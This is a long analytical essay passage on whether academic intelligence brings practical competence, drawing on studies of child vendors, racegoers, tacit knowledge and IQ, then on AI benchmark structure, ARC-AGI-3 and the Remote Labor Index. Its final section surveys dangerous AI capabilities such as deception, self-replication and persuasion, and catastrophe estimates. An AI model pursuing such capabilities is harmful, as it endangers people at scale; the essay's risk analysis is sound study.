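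Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Undercover researchers bought awkward quantities of two goods. For example, a buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, then hand over a 200-rupee note. The child had to add 16 and 21 to get 37, then give 163 rupees in change. In Kolkata, at least 95% of the 201 children in the first study got each transaction right by their second try, mostly in their heads. Only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test. Reading the problems aloud didn't help, since just 3% solved a similar division that way. In Delhi, the researchers found no difference in performance between children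 paid for correct answers and those paid a flat fee.

Schoolchildren who had never worked as sellers had the opposite difficulty. In Delhi, 56% of them could do the written division, compared with 15% of the market children. But in a pretend market set up by the researchers, only about 60% of the schoolchildren could work out what a customer owed, even with pen and paper and no time limit. Banerjee, an economist at MIT, told MIT News that the revelation for him was that "the one doesn't translate into the other."

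Some of the difference between the groups may have other causes, since the schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead. Such causes are less likely to explain why the same market child succeeded at the stall and failed on paper. The market skill was fairly narrow. The Delhi vendors were 96% accurate on imaginary sales of their own goods at their usual price, and 88% accurate if the price changed. Accuracy fell to 69% with a second item at another price, and to 61% when the two goods also came in unfamiliar units, such as by the piece instead of by weight. The skill worked best close to where the children had learned it, so "practical intelligence" may be too broad a term for it.

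### The racetrack

Arithmetic at a stall is fairly simple, so it doesn't show whether people with unimpressive test scores can also reason in complicated ways. In *A Day at the Races* (1986), Ceci and Liker studied 30 men who had been going to harness races for years. Fourteen were experts at predicting the odds on each horse at the start of a race. Those odds depend on how much the crowd bets on each horse, so an expert has to judge both the horses and the other gamblers.

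The men also judged 50 invented contests, each between an unnamed horse and a standard one. Ceci and Liker varied the facts about the unnamed horse, such as its recent times and the quality of its past opponents, to infer how each man combined them. How much weight the experts gave one fact depended on several others, so they were not simply adding up good and bad points. The complexity of their reasoning was unrelated to their IQ, and experts with low IQs used more complex reasoning than non-experts with high ones.

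That result is imprecise because the study had only 14 experts. If a sample that small shows no correlation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5. IQ could also affect how fast people learn to handicap horses, which a study of men with years of practice would miss. The study does show that a person with a low IQ score can reason in a complex way about a familiar subject. Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn, in *A day at the stock market*, report that this kind of knowledge doesn't carry over to unfamiliar situations until someone points out the similarities, so racetrack skill, like market arithmetic, seems limited to the setting where people learned it.

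### Tacit knowledge

Sternberg and his colleagues think much of practical competence is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and find hard to put into words. Hedlund and colleagues give the example of two army company commanders who had to judge how often to ask a micromanaging boss for help, which no manual had taught them. One learned to solve problems himself and to go to the boss only when he had to. The other took routine matters to the boss all the time and lost his command after 12 months.

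On their account, people pick up tacit knowledge without much instruction. It concerns what to do in a particular kind of situation, and it helps them achieve their own goals. Experience is necessary for acquiring it but not sufficient. In two studies, one of civilian managers and one of military leaders, people of higher rank scored higher on tests of tacit knowledge, but people who had spent longer in a job or organisation scored lower, perhaps because those who learn quickly move on.

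To build a test, researchers collect real incidents from which people in an occupation learned something important about the job. They turn each incident into a short description with several possible responses. For example, a manager whose two subordinates are quarrelling might see them separately or bring them together to air their grievances. Respondents either pick the best and worst responses or rate each one. Researchers then compare the answers with a standard, usually the opinions of experts.

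A simple way to score the ratings is to add up the squared differences from the experts' averages. Suppose the experts' averages are 8 out of 9 for separate meetings, 4 for a joint meeting and 2 for ignoring the quarrel. Someone who answers 7, 5 and 2 gets 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Someone who answers 4, 8 and 3 gets 16 + 16 + 1 = 33, a much worse score. But this method also gives a bad score to anyone who rightly disagrees with the experts.

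Hedlund and colleagues report that scores on tests of tacit knowledge usually have only a trivial correlation with scores on intelligence tests. Among military leaders, the correlation with verbal reasoning ranged from near zero to 0.25. In a study in Kenya it was negative, perhaps because some communities value practical skills over schooling. Higher tacit-knowledge scores were also associated with higher salaries, more sales and, among academic psychologists, more citations. In one study of business executives, tacit knowledge explained 32% of the variance in performance on a management simulation beyond what IQ explained. Among military leaders it explained only 4 to 6%, which is probably the better guide because that study rated leadership on the job. In early results from trials on more than 800 students starting an MBA, tests of practical problem-solving predicted both marks on a consulting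 project and ordinary grades, which complicates the theory that practical and academic ability are distinct.

### The dispute over practical intelligence

Sternberg and several co-authors argued in 2000 that there is a general factor of practical intelligence, distinct from g, that predicts success in life at least as well as g does. Sternberg also thinks that conventional views of intelligence favour people with strong memories and analytical skills, and that as a result some people with the talents to succeed are labelled unintelligent.

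The psychologist Linda Gottfredson rejected nearly all of this. In *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003), she wrote that Sternberg's main claims rested on "the illusion of evidence", which selective reporting made look stronger. She noted that the research on tacit knowledge consisted of a few, mostly poorly documented studies covering only five occupations. She also argued that no result from such studies could show that there was another highly general mental ability besides g. This argument is strong, because a salesperson and an army officer might both have real know-how with nothing in common, while a general factor of practical intelligence would require people who had one kind to be good at acquiring the other. Riot IQ, which sells intelligence tests and so has an interest in the answer, calls this a contradiction in the theory, because practical intelligence would have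 to be both tied to particular settings and general across them.

Sternberg replied in the same issue of the journal, defending his research programme as a validation of the theory, and Gottfredson then published a rejoinder. They disagreed partly about emphasis. In *Academic and practical intelligence* (2004), Grigorenko, Sternberg and colleagues accept that solid evidence shows the intelligence measured by conventional tests predicts performance to some degree in many situations. They wanted to supplement those tests with tests of practical intelligence.

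*Use of Situational Judgment Tests to Predict Job Performance* (2001), by Michael McDaniel and colleagues, offers another possible explanation for the low correlations between tacit knowledge and IQ. Some of the early research used Yale undergraduates, whom Yale had selected partly for high test scores. When everyone in a sample has similar scores, which statisticians call range restriction, those scores can't explain much of how people in the sample differ in tacit knowledge.

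The effect can be large. Suppose that IQ and some practical skill correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and a university admits only the top tenth on IQ. If IQ follows a bell curve, the spread of scores among the students is about 0.41 times the spread in the population. Write r for the full correlation and u for this ratio. The correlation among the students is then

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

which comes to about 0.23. The link between IQ and the skill is as strong as ever, but a study of these students would find less than half the correlation.

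Range restriction can't fully explain the near-zero correlations, because a study of Air Force recruits, a less select group than Yale students, found them too. But those recruits took a test designed for managers, a job few of them could have done. McDaniel and colleagues pooled many studies of situational judgement tests, which include tacit-knowledge tests, and estimated a corrected correlation of about 0.46 with general mental ability. *Practical intelligence and tacit knowledge*, a 2006 paper from Sternberg's own group, concedes that tests of specialised job knowledge may obscure a relationship between practical and general intelligence.

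Employers and researchers still use situational judgment tests, whatever they think of the theory. Kepes, Keener and colleagues surveyed 524 documents on these tests in *An Integrative, Systematic Review of the Situational Judgment Test Literature*. The National Research Council's *Measuring Human Capabilities* (2015) reports that such tests predict both technical and interpersonal performance well, but that measures of practical intelligence tend not to be useful when they duplicate cognitive tests. Gottfredson seems to have won the argument about a second general factor. Sternberg's more modest claim, that people learn useful things on the job that IQ tests miss, has held up better, and premise 2 requires only that claim.

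### Test scores and job performance

If academic and practical competence were unrelated, intelligence tests would not help employers choose workers. For many years psychologists thought these tests were among the best ways to do so. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51.

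Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered the estimated correlation between general mental ability and job performance to 0.31. They argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction. A large correction makes sense when an employer has hired only high scorers, but many of the studies tested existing staff whom employers had chosen in other ways. Their scores varied nearly as much as those of applicants, so the correction inflated the result. On the new estimates, structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, predicted job performance better than intelligence tests did, with a correlation of 0.42. A later analysis by Sackett's group, of 113 studies from this century, put the correlation for general mental ability at 0.22.

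How well a clever person can be expected to do a job depends considerably on which of these figures is used. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average does better on the test than about 98% of people. If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.51 gives this person about a 1 in 8 chance of doing the job worse than the average worker. The chance rises to about 1 in 4 at a correlation of 0.31 and 1 in 3 at 0.22. So very clever people are commonly mediocre at a job, even though high scorers do better on average.

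### Top earners, chief executives and politicians

Doing a job well doesn't necessarily give a person power. Sweden has unusually good data on people who reach top positions, because for decades nearly all young men took a cognitive test for military service, and researchers can link those scores to later careers. The results mostly leave out women.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners*, followed about 59,000 Swedish men. Higher earners had higher cognitive test scores up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Looking only at rich people would weaken the correlation between ability and pay, but it wouldn't produce this plateau. If the relationship were linear, the very richest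 would still have higher average scores than the merely rich. Something else, such as luck, family connections or other skills, seems to explain why the men at the very top earn more.

Chief executives are above average too, but usually not exceptional. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, used data on 1.3 million Swedish men and found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. The army had also recorded each man's height and had a psychologist interview him to assess traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. On a combined measure of cognitive ability, these traits and height, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5%. For every large-company chief executive, more than a hundred managers scored above this median but did not become chief executive of a large company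 during the study period.

Politics selects for ability as well. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues found that Swedish politicians scored higher on cognitive ability and leadership potential than the population they represented. The gap remained when the researchers compared people from the same families, so family privilege doesn't fully explain it.

Sceptics who say that academic brilliance seldom brings power are therefore right, partly because powerful positions are scarce. Sweden has far fewer large companies than men who score in the top 5%. But the data don't support the stronger claim that intelligence is unrelated to power, since people in those positions score well above average. The Swedish results also fit two explanations. Additional intelligence may stop helping after a certain point, or a test taken at 18 may miss mental abilities that matter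 later, such as charm, judgement and a sense of what other people want.

### "Humans from mice"

Critics of the sceptics prefer the second explanation. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, an answer on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that politicians, chief executives and pop stars often do better than nerds, but argues that this is true only of intelligence in the Hollywood sense of book smarts. In the book, "intelligence" means whatever separates humans from mice, including charisma. The brain produces both an orator's ability to move a crowd and an engineer's ability to design a rocket. An AI that was intelligent in this sense would have all of these abilities, even if different people excel at different ones.

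This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that practical skill lies outside intelligence. The street vendors and the racegoers were using their brains, and nothing in the research on tacit knowledge suggests that practical competence requires anything a machine couldn't have in principle. Some practical skills also depend on the body and on other people. An orator has a voice, a face and an audience willing to listen to a fellow human, and the soldier aiming a rifle, another of the website's examples, needs arms to hold it. But a machine could get around many of these limits, for instance by writing instead of speaking.

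Defining intelligence as whatever separates humans from mice does not by itself show that a human-level machine would be dangerous. Nearly every adult has that intelligence and can talk, plan, bargain and guess what others are thinking, yet most adults have very little power. The danger depends on whether the machine would match average people or the best orators, negotiators and organisers. Calling charisma a brain process doesn't tell us which to expect.

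It also doesn't show what a machine will learn from its training. The schoolchildren in Delhi had all the advantages of human brains over those of mice, but years of arithmetic lessons didn't prepare many of them to sell potatoes. A machine trained mainly on exam questions, proofs and programming problems could likewise excel at those and be poor at running a business. This supports the sceptics' inference that human-level academic competence needn't bring practical competence. But relying on that gap for safety would be risky, because the market children's practical skill was far better than their schoolwork, and the same could be true of a machine.

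Tacit knowledge seems hard for a machine to learn from text because people seldom write it down, but some of it can be put into words. The researchers who designed the tests asked experienced people what they had learned and turned the answers into written questions. In one experiment described by Hedlund and colleagues, people gained more tacit knowledge when the researchers prompted them to pick out the relevant information and combine it using rules of thumb. Developers could also let a machine practise real tasks and learn from the results, much as the vendors learned arithmetic by selling. Only tests on practical work can show how much practical skill AI systems have gained in these ways.

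## How uneven the abilities of AI systems are

AI systems have uneven abilities compared with people. Models that can beat scientists with PhDs at science questions can still fail to transcribe a piece of music. Yet a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so a single score captures most of the difference between two models. These findings are compatible because the score compares models with one another rather than with people.

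### The general factor among AI models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, checked whether 17 benchmarks rank AI models in the same order. For each pair of benchmarks it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The median across all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics.

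Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. It had complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 model versions, some of which were the same model set to think for longer. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. In people, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60%.

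Some of this correlation is an effect of age. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample that includes both will show high correlations whatever the tests measure. Psychologists would have the same problem if they tested children aged 5 to 15 and ignored their ages, because the older children would do better at everything. Epoch AI warns that its correlations partly reflect this effect, and that some are based on as few as five models.

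Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date, which explained about half the variation in the models' scores on the general factor. The adjustment reduced the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 versions, the size of that drop is very uncertain, and it could be zero. Krakauer made a similar adjustment to the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Steady progress therefore doesn't fully explain the general factor, since models released at about the same time also tend to be good or bad at many things together.

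### How models can improve together and stay uneven

AI models can show a strong general factor and still have very uneven abilities. In this invented example, an average person scores 100 on each of four abilities, and a developer releases three models in turn.

| | Science questions | Programming | Puzzles | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Second model | 130 | 110 | 70 | 50 |
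| Third model | 170 | 150 | 110 | 90 |
| Average person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each of the three models scores 40 points higher than the last on every ability, so any two abilities correlate perfectly across the models and the first principal component accounts for 100% of the variance. But each model also scores 80 points higher on science questions than on long projects, a gap that almost no person has.

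The correlations miss the unevenness because of how researchers calculate them. Write the score of model i on ability j as

sᵢⱼ = pⱼ + wⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where pⱼ is the models' average score on that ability, gᵢ is the model's general capability, wⱼ is how strongly the ability rises with general capability, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is left over. A correlation depends only on how far each score lies from the average, so the first step is to subtract pⱼ. But the list of averages, compared with the human scores, is the models' shared profile. Someone could take 50 points off every model's puzzle score without changing a single correlation.

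The example also shows that a system can have uneven abilities without being weaker than people in any of them. A fourth model with another 40 points on everything would score 210, 190, 150 and 130. It would beat the average person on all four, and its profile would be just as uneven as before. Sceptics who point to the unevenness of current AI therefore need a further reason to think that its weakest abilities will stay below the human level.

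### Evidence that real models share a profile

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, looked for such a profile in six AI systems from Google and OpenAI. They assembled about 19,500 benchmark questions and had two AI models rate how much of each ability every question required, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate the level at which it began to fail. They compare this to measuring how high an athlete can jump, which predicts the next attempt better than the percentage of bars the athlete has cleared.

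The six profiles were similar. Factual knowledge had the highest average, at 5.6, followed by social understanding and language at about 4. Planning averaged 2.0, and object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight) averaged 0.3. The systems' overall averages ranged from about 2.6 to 3.7, so abilities differed much more than systems did.

Less is known than these numbers suggest. Level 4 for planning and level 4 for language are not meant to be equally demanding, so a harsh scale for one ability would lower all six systems' scores on it and make their profiles look alike. The systems' raw accuracy varied less, from 46% on questions involving object permanence to 65% on those involving social understanding. Prunty and colleagues also had no human scores on the same questions.

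Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, compared models with people, although their human groups had only 9 to 11 members. They first confirmed that the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks shared a general factor. They then adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain one.

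People found this test harder when they had to remember their earlier moves. The models received a full record of the moves and still made mistakes, especially when they saw the boxes as a picture. Adding a written description to the picture raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1, although the description contained no new information. On a test of visual patterns, people did far better with pictures than with a version made of letters and symbols, while the models tended to do better with text. The best models matched or beat the human groups on the text versions of all three tests. The models date from about 2025, and newer ones may read pictures better, but the contrast is unlikely to be an accident of scoring.

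The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, which uses the popular word for this unevenness, argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. This is wrong as a claim about differences between models, because a model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on others very well, but it is a fair warning against judging a machine as one would judge a person. Anyone who can solve advanced mathematics problems can also work out how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them rather small. The answer is 190, and the size of the kiwis is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that irrelevant details like this made all the models they tested do substantially worse.

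### Why one factor dominates

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor in AI models' benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve. Scores still rise together in that world because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

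Benchmark scores look almost the same whether the link between abilities is contingent or deep, and the history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo fits a contingent link, because it played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs at a wide range of language tasks, which fits a deep link.

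The article's own evidence comes from variation in scores that the general factor doesn't explain. The first component accounted for about half the variance in Epoch's data, which is less than Zhu found. Epoch's collection of scores was larger but had more gaps, and Epoch had to estimate many missing values. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, in which an AI system works through many steps using software tools, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch called this component "Claudiness" because the top five models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, as a colleague had guessed from the list of benchmarks.

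Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but its models of the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the deep explanation were entirely right, that effort should have improved both. The article treats this as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. Even that is inconclusive, since training on one industry's tasks might also help with others. A better test would be a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model.

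The difference matters to the sceptics' argument. In a deep world, a developer who set out to build a better scientist would also get a better negotiator and organiser, so it would be hard to maintain a gap between academic and practical competence, even deliberately. In a contingent world, the gap could last until someone paid to close it, which is weak protection because businesses will pay well for systems that can negotiate and organise. According to the article, developers can be expected to keep raising every score as long as they can afford the data and computing power.

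### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argued in April 2026 that AI models are becoming more specialised. He grouped models into four periods and, for each period, calculated the first component's share of the variance in scores on the same four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
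|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But the 64% figure is based on only four models. With so few data points, even completely random scores on four benchmarks would line up to some extent, and the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average, which is barely distinguishable from 64%.

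The benchmarks had also become too easy. Krakauer notes that once leading models all score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates them and is useless for this kind of analysis. The small differences that remain are largely luck, and luck on one test doesn't carry over to another. When he instead pooled the models, adding them in order of release, the first component explained more than 90% of the variance throughout.

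He also reports that after he removed the general factor from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same result, though he considers it a sign of real trade-offs between abilities. The general factor gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. If the remaining scores vary by similar amounts on each benchmark, their average correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

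Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores in PhD-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. The first correlation was 0.92 among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 0.13 among those released in the following six months. Models may well be starting to specialise, but these samples are too small to establish it.

### People and AI models on the same scales

None of these analyses shows how far AI is from the human level, which depends on the people chosen for comparison. Krakauer describes a definition that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in October 2025. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, and count an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. This definition at least specifies whom to compare AI with, and brilliance in one specialty would not be enough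 to meet it.

A study completed around 1 September 2026 scored AI models and nine tiers of people on the same four axes. The tiers ranged from the average human through skilled generalists and domain experts to committees of experts. The researchers had begun with a single scale but found that no single ranking could fit the results of both people and models. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract visual puzzles and do no better than chance on PhD-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

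So the researchers gave every test-taker, human or machine, a score for each of four abilities. To predict a result on a benchmark, their formula multiplies each ability score by the weight that the benchmark gives it, adds up the four products and subtracts the benchmark's difficulty. An S-shaped curve turns the result into a fraction between 0 and 1, and a last step allows for guessing. On an exam with four options per question, someone whose weighted abilities added up to the difficulty would get 0.5 from the curve and an expected score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 63%. The four-ability version predicted scores that the researchers had held back much better than a single scale did.

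The best AI models compared with people as follows:

| Ability | Typical tests | Best AI models around 1 September 2026 | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | PhD-level science questions, very hard mathematics | Above every human tier | Already passed |
| Abstract puzzles | Visual patterns with an unstated rule | Probably above the average person, below experts | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, past top performers by mid-2028 |
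| Long agentic tasks | Freelance projects, software engineering | About level with a skilled generalist | Past committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering | Reading and common-sense questions from earlier years | Unknown, as nobody had run the leading models on the main tests | None |

AI models have a large lead over human experts on science tests, but the researchers conclude that these tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On one set of difficult science questions, the best model scored 95% and domain experts scored 81%. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, the best model scored 81% and people with PhDs in the field scored 43%. Those people presumably know their own specialities well, but the questions cover the whole subject. Every model tested in science since 2023 has outscored the human comparison groups, including models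 that nobody would have trusted to run a laboratory.

The study's main weakness is a lack of data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Many different sets of abilities would fit so few scores, so the researchers had to add assumptions. They favored estimates that placed each new release in a family of models above the one before. They also required a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as each of its members.

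That second assumption helps the calculation, but it rules out the unevenness that sceptics care about. Premise 2 is that people's abilities are uneven, so an expert in one field may be worse than a generalist at practical work. In this study, an expert can't be worse than a generalist at anything. The results can therefore show how AI compares with an idealised ranking of people, but not how uneven real experts are.

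Even with these assumptions, the calculation didn't always give the same answer. The researchers ran it ten times, and the results in the table come from the six runs that agreed. The other four fitted the scores equally well but placed the human tiers differently. In those four, the best models were still below the average person at abstract puzzles but were about to pass every human tier on long agentic tasks. The human scores for agentic tasks came from only a handful of measurements, so the study's results are least certain for the ability closest to practical competence. On these tasks, the data fit both a model that is roughly level with a skilled generalist and one that is close to outperforming a committee of experts.

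If the central forecasts are right, the best models will outperform domain experts on all three measured axes by about mid-2027. Step 3 of the sceptics' argument, that a machine matching people need not excel at everything, would still hold logically. But the period when AI was strong in some ways and weaker than experts in others would have been short.

### Puzzles without instructions

The models' weakness at puzzles was already shrinking when the study appeared. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games with no stated rules or goal, so players have to work out what to do by trial and error. Practical problems are similar in that people have to formulate them for themselves. Every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Newer models did no better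 that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

Some of the weakness came from the test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at these games. The official set-up did not keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next. When OpenAI kept that reasoning and condensed the older parts of the record, the score tripled. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

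OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, improved even under the standard conditions. Buntz reports that in early September it scored 62.7% under those conditions and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that once the model had figured out how a game worked, it generally needed about as many moves as people did. The foundation had expected machines to need far more exploration.

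According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter by December. The foundation also runs a competition on ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests that defined puzzle ability in the four-axis study. The winning entry scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, but it was built for the competition, so its score is weaker evidence about general-purpose models.

This strange failure went from near-total to nearly gone in about six months, partly because of a change of settings. Sceptics often treat such failures as evidence of a lasting limit, but a low score can mean either that a system lacks an ability or that the testers haven't found out how to bring it out.

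### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on jobs that clients paid for rather than on games. The jobs include architecture, animation, audio production, data analysis and web design. The index contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the AI's work with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's version at least as good.

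When the index came out in late 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about 6. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Anthropic's Fable 5. The best rate had risen roughly sixfold in under eight months.

Better models are only part of the reason, because the testers also improved the set-up. Each system now had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The newer figures are a better guide to what AI can do with good support, but they don't isolate how much the models themselves improved.

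In one failed project, a client supplied plans and photographs of a bathroom and asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures of the new design. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that too easily accepted work like this. It put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, almost three times the human judges' figure, because checking a 3D file properly requires the same skill with software that the AI systems lacked.

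An automation rate of 15.8% can be consistent with the four-axis study, which used this same index as one of its tests and put the best models level with a skilled generalist on long tasks. The index compares the AI with a different professional on each project. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers. A good architect would probably fail at most of the animation and audio jobs, so a single person might also score low. The index is closer to a test of whether a machine matches the relevant specialist at everything, which is the most demanding meaning of "human-level".

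On the Remote Labor Index, the length of a project was a poor guide to whether AI could do it, as models' success rate did not fall on longer projects. The Center for AI Safety found that current models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a professional can do quickly. Researchers often summarise progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete reliably, measured in human working time. This works well for programming, but a long time horizon in software can't be read as a general measure of practical competence.

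### Whether the practical gap is closing

In people, tests of tacit knowledge often correlate only weakly with intelligence tests. Among AI models, academic and practical scores are much more closely linked. Four of the twelve benchmarks that Zhu studied imitate paid work or tasks with many steps, such as customer service in banking. They correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other and did not form a separate factor. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its score on a work-related one. Allowing for several abilities instead of one raised this to 81%, so the work benchmarks do not measure exactly the same thing as the academic ones. Still, the model with the best academic scores will usually be among the best at practical work too.

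An AI model that ranks above other models can still perform poorly by human standards. In mid-2026, the leading models outperformed domain experts on difficult science questions but matched professionals on fewer than one in six freelance projects. They may have lacked the ability to plan. When Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities their work required, planning was among the most important for nearly every activity, but it was among the weakest abilities of the six AI systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system, scored 4.25 on planning, nearly two levels above the next best, while the six systems differed relatively little in knowledge and language.

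The gap is closing quickly for work with a clear brief. Some of this is automatic, since a model that already gets 95% of science questions right can gain only five more points, and its practical scores will catch up even if they rise slowly. But a sixfold increase in completed freelance projects is a real gain in practical skill, and progress on games without instructions suggests that the gain extends to problems with unclear goals.

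Less is known about work that nobody has defined in advance. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and found that their tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A benchmark made of separate projects can include the work of a freelance animator who is given a script and a voice recording, but it leaves out what the owner of the animation studio has to do, such as finding clients, deciding which ones to trust, keeping the staff from leaving and noticing when the business is in trouble.

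## How many abilities a dangerous act requires

AI systems may lack the skills to run an animation studio, but that makes them harmless only if causing severe harm requires the same skills. Premise 4 of the sceptics' argument is that severe danger requires excelling at nearly everything, or else at gaining power. Whether that is true depends on the harm. Some acts require one or two abilities at a very high level, others require many at a moderate level, and a human accomplice can often supply what a machine lacks.

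### What counts as a dangerous capability

The term "dangerous capabilities" came into wide use in 2023, when Toby Shevlane and colleagues proposed that developers test AI models for them before release. Researchers usually define the term with a list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about AI systems that could cause mass harm through deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, hacking, AI development, awareness of their own situation or spreading copies of themselves. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from such capabilities over five years if organisations added no new safeguards. The survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have had different harms in mind.

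AI companies need narrower definitions because they use them to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it meets five criteria: it has a plausible path to harm, it can be measured, and the harm would be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI deals with persuasion separately, with measures such as limits on political campaigning, so there is no agreed list of dangerous capabilities.

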